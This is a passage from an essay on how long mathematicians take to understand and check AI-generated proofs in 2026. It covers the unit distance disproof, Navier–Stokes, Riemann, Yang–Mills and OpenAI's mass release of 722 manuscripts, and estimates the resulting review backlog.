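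Much of the evidence also comes from ideas that researchers selected because they were teachable. Brinkmann and colleagues adjusted their task until people could learn the strategy, and Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another AI system could learn. Schut and colleagues also accept that in other fields people may need new language to describe what a machine knows. The grandmasters did not need it because they recognise patterns in chess positions so well. A finding that depends on unfamiliar definitions takes longer to absorb, since readers have to learn the definitions before they can understand the examples.

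Finally, the rules of Go don't change, so professionals have been able to spend ten years on one body of ideas. Even so, the essayist Karlsson observes that they are not keeping up with the programs. The Go studies measure how quickly players absorbed part of what the programs had discovered, but not how many separate discoveries a profession could absorb in a year if new ones kept arriving in different subjects.

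Some differences make research easier, though. A Go player has to recall an idea unaided during a timed game, while a scientist can look it up, ask an AI system about it or call a colleague. Scientists can also spend weeks on one important result, whereas the participants in Brinkmann's experiment had minutes. And the Go programs of 2017 could not explain their moves in words, so the improvement in human play that followed does not show what a good explanation could add.

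The learning times from games and lessons are probably closer to a minimum for research than to an average. They leave out almost all the work of simplifying a result and connecting it to the rest of its subject, which Tao calls proof digestion when the result is a proof. Scientists had been simplifying the material that Kestin's physics students learned for generations, but the first readers of a machine's proof have to do that work themselves.

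## How long mathematicians take to understand an AI proof

Once mathematicians know a proof is correct, they reorganise it, remove whatever it doesn't need and connect it to the rest of the subject. Tao calls this proof digestion. Mathematics is the best field for timing this work because a proof needs no laboratory, patients or regulator, so once it is public, nearly all the remaining delay comes from the time people take to work through it.

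Between May and November 2026, AI systems produced proofs about four famous problems. For each proof, it helps to distinguish when the AI finished it, when someone confirmed it, when specialists could explain it, and when people first extended it.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at a distance of one step and 12 at a distance of five steps, because 3² + 4² = 5² adds eight slanting directions to the four straight ones. Shrinking the grid until five steps measure one unit therefore triples the number of unit distances, from about 2n to about 6n. At 65 steps, or 5 × 13, each point has 36 such neighbours. Erdős used longer distances of this kind as the grid grew, so his count rose slightly faster than n.

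He believed that nothing could do much better, and conjectured that for any fixed ε above zero, a large enough set of n points has fewer than n^(1+ε) unit distances. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, OpenAI announced the solution exactly six months before the Riemann proof, which puts the announcement on 20 May 2026. An internal model had found ever larger sets of points with more than n^(1+ε) unit distances for one fixed ε.

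The counterexample starts from the same grid. Each grid point can represent a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some primes split into factors in this number system, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), which creates the extra neighbours. Erdős stayed in this system and used more primes as n grew. The model instead fixed the set of primes and used larger number systems, called number fields, of increasing degree. In the fields it chose, each of these primes splits into as many factors as the degree allows, so the number of steps of equal length grows exponentially with the degree.

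The whole numbers of such a field form a grid in a space with many dimensions. The model projected a bounded piece of that grid onto the plane, using fields in which a step of length one in one projection has length one in all of them. Fields of higher degree also have sparser grids, which reduces the number of unit distances. But since the 1960s mathematicians have known how to build infinite towers of fields, each containing the last, in which the loss per dimension stays below a fixed limit. With enough splitting, the gain is larger than the loss.

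Nine mathematicians then worked through the proof, and their paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), gives a complete version in a few pages. The model had used many primes, once each, and had to control how they all split while limiting the complexity of the fields. After reading this, Will Sawin noticed that high powers of a single prime, such as 101, are enough. The group also replaced towers whose degrees are powers of three with towers based on powers of two, which are simpler to write down. They could not tell why the model had avoided these, although one line of its working mentions "nuisances".

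They also calculated an explicit exponent, 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. The excess over 1 is so small that n^(6.24 × 10⁻³⁸) reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. But Erdős's conjecture ruled out any fixed excess, however small.

Alon and colleagues do not record how long the proof took to digest, but it was probably a matter of weeks. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the proof, soon convinced himself it was right and spent the following weekend on variants. The group also worked from a good text, because people had already used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the model's exposition. Victor Wang thinks even a slightly longer argument might have slowed the work, because people would have been less willing to check the details.

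The proof also seems to depend on few new ideas. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, describes a rough measure of a proof's difficulty that his group at Cambridge has discussed:

2^k + t

An expert would need hints amounting to k yes-or-no choices to rebuild the proof in time t. Someone without the hints may have to try every combination of choices, which is eight for k = 3 and more than a million for k = 20. Gowers suspects that a short list of hints is enough for the unit distance proof: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and try fields of increasing degree.

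The measure is about finding proofs, but it may also explain why finding a proof and absorbing it can take such different amounts of time. A reader who has the hints can skip the search and needs only t, while a reader who has a long proof without the hints must first extract them. Much of digesting a proof consists of extracting these hints.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had gathered the same experts a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent reading and thinking about the model's solution. If so, absorbing the proof took about as long as discovering it would have, and the model's main contribution was to pursue a possibility that most experts had dismissed. Nobody can test this. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample and failed, and he warns that it is "tempting to look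 at a completed proof and declare it obvious".

The group did more than tidy up the proof. Sawin tested its method on two related problems, counting the distinct distances in the plane and the unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both. Knowing where a method stops working is a good sign that people understand it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, asks whether each AI proof has taught people something new about the problem. His answer here is "a moderated yes", because number theory is more useful in geometry than people suspected, but the proof provides no new geometric tools.

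### Navier–Stokes

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One is whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can when an outside force pushes the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, at a cost of perhaps $6 million to $10 million, and that the resulting paper is 166 pages long. OpenAI released a Lean version of the proof with the paper, so mathematicians did not have to wait for a machine check.

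Understanding came much more slowly. About two weeks later, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stood, though he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. The paper lacks what Gowers calls hints, because it does not explain which parts are important and which are routine.

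Two weeks is not long to study 166 pages, and these comments may seem too harsh in a year. But the field was unusually well prepared. Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. Specialists who had been getting close to an answer still learned very little from this one, which suggests that the writing was more of an obstacle than any unfamiliarity with the subject.

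Readers also did not know about the mismatch between the paper and the Lean code for the first four weeks, until Hansen's team reported it on 6 October. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, Hindustan Times reports. Anyone who wants to understand the certified proof may therefore have to start from the code. At a meeting at the Royal Society on 29 October, seven weeks after the release, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, complained there that AI companies do only one part of the job.

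Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, collects accounts of a dispute over whether OpenAI drew on unpublished work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies that it did.

The institute stated on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". However, its rules require a solution to be in print for two years and to win general acceptance, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, so official recognition could not come before late 2028. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper in which they claim a blow-up with no outside force. Their work probably does not extend OpenAI's proof, because they had been pursuing their own approach since before September. Outsiders could not fully check the paper when it appeared, because the pair had not yet released a file of numerical data that a key step needs.

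### The Riemann hypothesis

HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), which takes its dates from Alpöge's four-page note, reports that he and Claude began the main work on 6 October, made the decisive breakthrough on 15 November and reached a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis a day later. Finding the proof took about six weeks, and independent experts certified it one day after its release. One separate program checked the proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and another in just under 28 minutes.

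Alpöge could explain only part of what he had released. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a long chain of transformations. According to IBTimes UK, Alpöge had not fully mastered some of the subjects involved, including higher-rank automorphic forms. He also had no readable text. In his note, he mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, a figure he later called a joke.

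Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that the author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari disagreed. He borrowed Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, and argued that Alpöge had found the one with the proof and taken it off the shelf without claiming to have written it. "Now the work on RH can begin," he wrote, as Hindustan Times reports. Conrad's complaint has some merit, because an author who publishes a proof before fully understanding it leaves others to work it out. But publishing also let many people start at once, and they made progress within days.

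On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, cut the 17.4 million lines of code to 76,000, according to Root.cz. They also released a longer version of about 300,000 lines that is more readable, so cutting lines doesn't always make a proof easier to follow.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published an analysis explaining the core argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but cannot be large. These properties conflict, much as a positive whole number divisible by a million cannot be smaller than a million. Two expositions in ordinary mathematical language, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, also appeared. AI did a substantial share of the work on both, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full.

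Mathematicians had an outline of the Riemann proof within about ten days, but fully understanding it will take longer. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in early December the Clay institute had not decided whether to award the prize, and quotes Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understood the proof. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* is more hopeful and describes Fields medallists as starting to understand it. WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* says full understanding will probably take several months. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told the magazine that mathematicians working together could reduce the argument to fewer than 10,000 readable pages, and possibly fewer than 1,000.

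Mathematicians already assumed that the hypothesis was true, so they wanted a proof mainly for the new ideas it would bring to other problems. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes Tao as saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from Alpöge and Claude. A 15-step outline has some value, but it is still far from a technique that other mathematicians can use.

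Axiom Math's extension of the method came on 29 November, before anyone claimed to understand the whole proof. This is weak evidence that research can build on results people have not absorbed, because it is a single case, not yet fully confirmed, and the new theorem covers functions closely related to those in the original.

### Yang–Mills

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces. The Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory has a rigorous definition (existence) and predicts no massless particles (the mass gap). OpenAI claimed to have proved only the existence part.

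*Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, quotes OpenAI's dates for the proof. The company's models produced a written proof on 9 September, about a week after OpenAI began its effort on the Millennium problems, and finished translating it into Lean code on 16 October. The translation took more than four times as long as finding the proof. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October but gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The committee wanted to make sure the proof was correct before releasing it.

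On 10 November the five said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. They had checked that the code corresponded to the problem, but according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. That text was held back, but Woit reports in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to derive similar explanations from the code.

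The committee released the 1,147 pages after about a month of criticism. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit describes the committee's assessments as mainly checks that the Lean code matches the written claims. He calls the assessments on related physical theories highly incomplete.

Woit also disputes what OpenAI has proved. The official problem statement, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes a weak kind of existence unless the solver also proves further properties, such as a mass gap. Woit thinks the OpenAI proof is of this weak kind. But the committee, which includes Jaffe, judged that the model had met the existence requirement, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Deciding whether the proof meets the prize conditions takes people who know the subject well, because neither Witten's praise nor Lean can settle it.

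Few people understand the proof, which builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten remembers the programme as very complicated but without obvious obstacles, and believes that ten people like Balaban would have completed it by the 1990s. In his view, then, the human version of the argument was delayed by about 40 years because too few people worked on it.

### How long human proofs took

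Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, in three papers between November 2002 and July 2003. The papers totaled only about 70 pages and left out many details. Perelman lectured on the proof in the United States in 2003. Three teams worked through it and released full accounts in 2006, about three and a half years after the first paper.

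Perelman had worked on the Poincaré conjecture for roughly seven years. If an AI system had produced the same 70-page proof in a week, and readers had still needed three and a half years to understand it, the total time from starting work to understanding would have fallen from about 10.5 years to 3.5. By Amdahl's law, the whole process would have been only about 3 times faster, even though producing the proof was hundreds of times faster.

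In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof combined about 300 pages of text with extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check every calculation. Hales then led a project to verify it formally, which finished in 2014. Readers could follow his strategy all along, so most of the 16 years were spent confirming the result.

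In 2025, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told Spektrum that turning one page of a textbook proof into code took several days or even weeks. Machines have since made this much faster. Alpöge released his proof already in code, and experts certified it in a day.

Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns how the prime factors of two whole numbers relate to those of their sum, shows how badly attempts to understand a proof can go. In August 2012 he posted more than 500 pages, written in a theory of his own that hardly anyone else knew. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap in a crucial step. Mochizuki rejected their criticism, and the papers appeared in 2021 in a journal where he was chief editor. Most number theorists outside his circle remained unconvinced. A correct Lean version would have settled whether the proof works, but mathematicians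 would still have had to learn the theory to understand it.

| Proof | Time to find it | Release | Confirmation | Explanation by specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | One run of the model | 20 May 2026 | Human readers, probably within weeks | Probably within weeks |
| Navier–Stokes, with a force | 88 hours | 8 September 2026 | Lean version on release | Very little after two weeks; still under way after seven |
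| Riemann | About six weeks | 20 November 2026 | 21 November 2026 | Outline in about ten days; incomplete in early December |
| Yang–Mills existence | About a week | Code around 10 November 2026; text some weeks later | 10 November 2026, but critics dispute what it proves | Incomplete on 10 November |
| Poincaré | About 7 years | 2002–2003 | 2006 | 2006 |
| Kepler | Years | 1998 | 2014, by formal proof | Strategy early; calculations only by machine |
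| abc | Years | 2012 | None that most experts accept | Only a small circle claims to understand it |

In three of the four AI cases, mathematicians are still working to understand the proof, so the time recorded so far is only a minimum. The Riemann proof had been public for about two weeks in early December 2026, and at the same stage in 2002 hardly anyone had digested Perelman's work either. It is too early to say whether people understand AI proofs more slowly than human ones.

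### Why the times differ so much

Length seems to explain part of the difference in how long proofs take to understand. Nobody could read 17 million lines of code, while the digested unit distance proof fits in a few pages. A second proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that length slows readers whoever the author is. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They were still working through it in late November, and Defector reports that it had substantial gaps. Omissions can slow readers too. Perelman's 70 pages took longer to absorb than many books do, because readers had to fill in what he had left out.

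A proof that builds on known ideas is quicker to understand only if its readers know those ideas. The unit distance proof combined tools that algebraic number theorists use regularly, and OpenAI brought in several of them to read it. The Yang–Mills proof also builds on existing work, but few physicists or mathematicians had mastered Balaban's methods. Mochizuki's theory was so new that almost nobody could judge it.

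The quality of the writing probably explains much of the difference in how long mathematicians took to understand the unit distance and Navier–Stokes proofs. Both problems had many interested experts, and both solutions used ideas close to existing ones. But people had already edited the unit distance proof before its readers received it, and Arul Shankar, one of the nine, found it "quite well written up", while the Navier–Stokes paper was 166 pages long with no guide to what mattered. Buckmaster said that his own hurried paper on related equations was not well written either, but that "at least the introduction has all the key ideas". A few pages like that might have saved readers of OpenAI's paper weeks.

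Four cases are too few to separate these causes, because a simple proof also tends to be short, familiar and easy to explain. Mathematicians may have understood the unit distance proof quickly mainly because it was the easiest of the four.

The number of experts matters too, because they can divide the work. Programmers shortened Alpöge's proof, number theorists outlined it and other teams rewrote it in ordinary language, all in the same ten days. Few of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October are likely to get nearly as much attention.

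Like the Go players who had Leela Zero, readers of a proof may learn faster if they can question whoever found it. Perelman answered questions at his lectures. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Tao sees some advantage in having a human author to consult about the Riemann proof. But Alpöge cannot yet answer questions about the parts Claude worked out. He used an internal version of Claude, and OpenAI's proofs also came from internal models, so mathematicians outside these companies have to question publicly available AI systems, which did not find the proofs.

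## What happens when results arrive faster than people can check them

Teams of mathematicians and programmers were working on the Riemann proof within days of its release. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. There were far too many for each to have a team working on it that quickly, so mathematicians first had to decide which ones to open.

An unreleased model produced most of the material. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost of that computing power at $100 to $1,000. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published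 the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%.

### Corrections and withdrawals

A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying which results depended on which.

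Seventeen changes among 722 manuscripts is 2.4%, but the error rate could be higher because people had not checked all of them. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half the results came out without full verification. OpenAI says it found the sign error in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. That article, from 29 November, still gives the number of withdrawals as three. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones.

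About 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements match the original problems.

The comparison is easy for some results. The zeros of the zeta function that matter for the Riemann hypothesis have real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that all of these real parts equal 1/2. A 199-page manuscript from October claims that none is above 7/8. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Someone outside OpenAI has already repeated the Lean check, and Leech and colleagues list a follow-up paper.

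Hilbert's tenth problem is harder to settle. It asks for an algorithm that can tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists. An October manuscript claims the same for solutions in fractions. It has no Lean version, and it depends on two other new results from the same release that nobody has confirmed. If each of the three had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three are right would be

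0.9³ = 73%

The sign error reached two further papers through the same kind of dependence.

### How experts chose what to read

Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reports. Across the whole release, 42% had one, so a specialist can't assume that the average applies to their own subject. Choosing what to read also took work, since the list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called going through it overwhelming.

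Other readers started with a problem they already cared about. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, was kinder about the ones he looked at, which he thought did a better job of citing other authors.

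Readers can quickly judge a paper's topic and readability, but they can't tell from either whether its proof is correct. A reader who throws out an unreadable paper may miss a correct proof of an important theorem.

A few people have used results without reading the proofs closely. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that October's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, had spared him some technical complications, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). He also said he did not know whether anyone understood the proof yet, and nobody had verified it. If the proof is wrong, any work Kim builds on it will have the same gap.

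### Why the proofs are slow to read

Some of the manuscripts are nearly 200 pages long, and the style of AI proofs may also slow readers down. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook of geometry and number theory. For each proposition, the model could cite Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and any earlier propositions, but it was not given the human proof. The team then compared the models' citations with those in a standard English translation.

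About 40% of the models' citations went to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human proofs. When the models did cite theorems, they tended to cite earlier ones. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". It makes a proof harder to skim, because an expert can grasp an idea quickly from a one-line reference to a familiar theorem. When an author rebuilds the same idea from definitions, the expert may have to follow every step before recognising it.

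The human proofs averaged 314 words, Claude Opus 4.6's 568 and Claude Fable 5.1's 702. GPT-6 Astra's averaged only 375, but the model cited more sources per proposition than any other, so a short proof can also be dense. The difference from human proofs grew with difficulty. Opus took a really different route about 10% of the time where the human proof was shortest, and 69% of the time where it was longest. Research problems are much harder than Euclid's, so mathematicians may find the October proofs even stranger.

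But the experiment did not time any readers. The models also had to list everything they used, while the translation leaves some basic assumptions unstated, so part of the gap comes from different ways of recording citations.

The October release is also in Lean code, and Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured 96 projects from OpenAI's library. One of his measures concerns intermediate claims, or lemmas. A lemma shortens a proof if the author uses it several times. Suppose it takes 20 lines to prove and one line to cite:

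Used five times: 20 + 5 = 25 lines, instead of 100

Used once: 20 + 1 = 21 lines, instead of 20

Aryal compared each proof with a version that has no intermediate claims and instead repeats each claim's argument wherever the proof needs it. In OpenAI's code, 40% of proofs were larger with their claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the shortening possible from proving each repeated piece once and reusing it, while Mathlib's achieved 73%. Some of that gap comes from automated tools that fill in routine steps, but among proofs that don't use them, OpenAI's figure was still 55%, against 86% for Mathlib.

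A lemma that saves no space can still help a reader by marking a stage in the argument, so not all of Aryal's 40% is waste. Mathlib is also a polished library, and people's first drafts would probably look worse. Still, a reader of OpenAI's code finds many claims that contribute little to the argument and has no quick way to tell them from the few that matter.

Translating a readable proof into Lean can make it far longer. The research organisation Epoch AI gives the example of the unit distance proof, which grew from 18 pages of text to 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked one deep theorem that the text could cite.

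### The audit of the August results

OpenAI had released a much smaller batch of ten results on 1 August, in subjects from geometry to cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the computing used to find the solutions cost about $2,000. People then turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each one into Lean.

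*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of these results, all written by 27 August, and found no unresolved confirmed error in any main result. It doesn't claim to have rebuilt all ten proofs. The assessments vary a lot in depth, and three of the ten chapters have only one each. The Sienickis also wrote part of the record they were assessing, so the audit is not fully independent.

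One apparent error in the manuscript was the reviewers' own mistake. A key formula in Chapter 6, which concerns a game with many rounds, contains the probability of losing a round, written as the symbol for winning with a bar on top. The software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so reviewers in an early audit criticised a formula that was not in the manuscript and had to withdraw the objection. People who check a lot of work quickly also have to spend time on false alarms like this.

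Chapter 8, on a conjecture about the volume of convex shapes, remains the weakest case. Two reviewers found no error, but one of them asked for major revisions because several steps were too compressed to verify independently. Lean had accepted a formal version of the theorem, but the Sienickis still consider the chapter's verification incomplete.

Other researchers had built on some of the ten results by the time the audit appeared on 10 September. Fournier-Facio, and separately Kun and Thom, used the method of Chapter 3 to construct new examples of non-sofic groups, algebraic objects that finite ones can't approximate in a certain sense. Song proved a stronger version of Chapter 7's theorem about how hard it is to find the closest point in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. If Song's proof is right and uses the same definitions, the weaker theorem is also true, even if no one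 has checked OpenAI's argument.

| | August release | October release |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 results | 372 problems, 722 manuscripts |
| Who prepared the text | People, with the model's help | Mostly the model |
| Lean proofs | All ten | About 42% of main results |
| Known problems | No confirmed error in a main result | 3 manuscripts withdrawn, 14 revised |
| Reuse by others | Several papers within six weeks | A few early cases |

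Researchers absorbed the August results quickly, and the small number of results and the human preparation probably both helped. But OpenAI may also have picked its ten best results, which would have attracted follow-up work anyway.

### Searching the release for reusable methods

A proof can be useful to people who don't care about its theorem, because it may contain a method that works elsewhere. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for such methods in 38 of the 372 problem families, choosing families with famous problems. For each one, an AI system read the manuscript, usually picked out up to three promising methods, traced how the proof used them and searched for earlier versions. It then graded each method as new, a new combination of known tools, incremental or unclear.

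By 11 October, five days after the release, the survey covered about a tenth of the families. People alone could hardly have worked that fast. But Xie did not run any of the Lean code, and he presents the survey as a guide for readers, without guaranteeing that the proofs are right. The literature searches were also incomplete. One pattern he reports is "rediscovery without citation", where a proof reinvents a known idea without mentioning the original.

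Xie took a lemma from a manuscript about circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates. The manuscript shows that a certain problem needs very large circuits if signals can pass through only three layers of gates. Xie used the lemma to argue that the same problem needs large circuits for any fixed number of layers. He leaves the proof to a separate paper, so the result is promising but not yet confirmed. Still, it suggests that AI can help people notice useful ideas, the first step in absorbing them, even when nobody has finished checking the source.

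### Cheap papers and human reviewers

Outside mathematics, there is usually no tool like Lean to do part of the checking. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that produce whole research papers. One, The AI Scientist, produced papers for about $15 each. Another, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or about one every 2.3 hours.

Suppose all 100 went to a conference where each paper gets three reviewers and each reviewer spends four hours on it:

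100 × 3 × 4 = 1,200 hours

Reviewers would spend more than five times as long judging the 100 papers as the system spent writing them. Low quality would not shorten the reviewing much, because reviewers have to read a bad paper before they can reject it. If ten of the papers were good enough to accept, reviewers would spend 120 hours for each one accepted. Kong and colleagues report that fully automated systems do not yet consistently meet the standards of major conferences, so fewer might be accepted and the reviewing time for each could be higher.

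AI could review the papers too, but Kong and colleagues find that automated reviews can be coherent yet too lenient or easy to manipulate. A conference that relied on them might accept many papers that only look like research.

The alternative is for whoever produces the results to do more of the checking. In September, an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study asked AI companies to publish the model, the instructions and the computing time behind each result, with a formal proof where possible, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts verified with Lean, a proof checker. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues have language models write their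 proofs directly in Lean, so that software can reject faulty ones before anyone reads them.

Publishing formal proofs alongside results seems practical, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's models needed 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof and only another 17 to formalise and verify it. If formalising a proof takes so much less time than finding it, a company has little excuse for publishing hundreds of results without formal proofs, except where Lean's library lacks the necessary background.

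### Whether most results can be ignored

One reply is that a large volume of results does no harm, because nobody has to read all 722 manuscripts. Mathematicians can read the few that matter to them and leave the rest in the repository.

The reply works well for famous problems, because their importance is obvious from the title. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University on one of the October proofs: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". Waiting can also save effort. Six weeks after OpenAI's 199-page paper on the zeta function, Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis, which implies the paper's main claim. The paper's method may still be useful, but anyone who wanted only the theorem no longer needs to read it.

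Less famous results are harder to sort by importance. Some questions in the release are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them, rather than anyone at OpenAI. When a person poses a question, at least one expert usually wants the answer, but if the model posed it, readers have to work out whether anyone should care.

It also takes expertise to tell whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom had listed the problems as open on his website because he did not know of those solutions. The mathematics was correct, so a Lean certificate would not have revealed the mistake.

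The same result can also arrive several times. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) solves an open problem about how hard it is to measure the sensitivity of certain neural networks. An AI pipeline and two other groups independently published proofs of the same result or close variants, so a reader who wants the best version has to compare all four. Das and colleagues tried to make this easier by focusing on explaining the geometry clearly, which may be the most useful contribution once several proofs exist.

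Their paper also shows the risk of ignoring a result. Part of it relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. Hindustan Times reports that on 26 October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the hypothesis. If the disproof is right, the running-time limits that Das and colleagues derive from the hypothesis lose their support, as do many others in computer science. Researchers who ignored the disproof could then spend years working from a false assumption.

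AI systems could do the sorting, but they are not reliable enough to do it alone. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the October results, it called at least one of the high-profile ones "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. The model may have been right, but it might also dismiss a correct result because it is surprising, and readers most need to find the surprising results.

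The time needed to sort the manuscripts depends on what a reader wants to know. At an hour each, the whole release would take 722 hours, which a few dozen specialists could finish in a week. At a week each, it would take one person about 14 years. An hour is probably enough to see whether a theorem is relevant to one's own research, but it is rarely enough to tell whether an unverified 100-page proof is correct or whether there is a useful lemma on page 80.

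### How long the queue might be

The backlog formula uses the number of results that arrive each month and the number that people absorb, but neither is known well enough for a proper estimate. OpenAI's results came in bursts, with ten in August, one in September, then 372 problems and three more in October. An average over those months would depend almost entirely on one day.

The August audit gives a very rough idea of the checking rate. Its reviewers assessed ten results in just under four weeks, so about ten a month. If a similar project took on the October release at that pace, and nothing else arrived, it would need

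372 / 10 = 37 months

If the reviewers skipped the 42% with Lean proofs, and those proofs were spread evenly across the problems, about 216 would remain to review, which would take 22 months. This estimate excludes the time needed to compare the formal statements with the original problems.

These figures could be too high, because many mathematicians will check results without joining any project. They could also be too low, because the August reviewers worked from clearer manuscripts and did not fully verify everything they assessed. Ten such projects in parallel would cut the 37 months to less than four if they could find enough specialists, but for some of the 372 problems there may be only a few in the world.

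## Whether AI assistance speeds up whole projects

Most people who use AI at work have an assistant that does part of a job for them, unlike the mathematicians who opened OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which contained finished results. Halving the time that part takes might shorten the whole project a lot or hardly at all.

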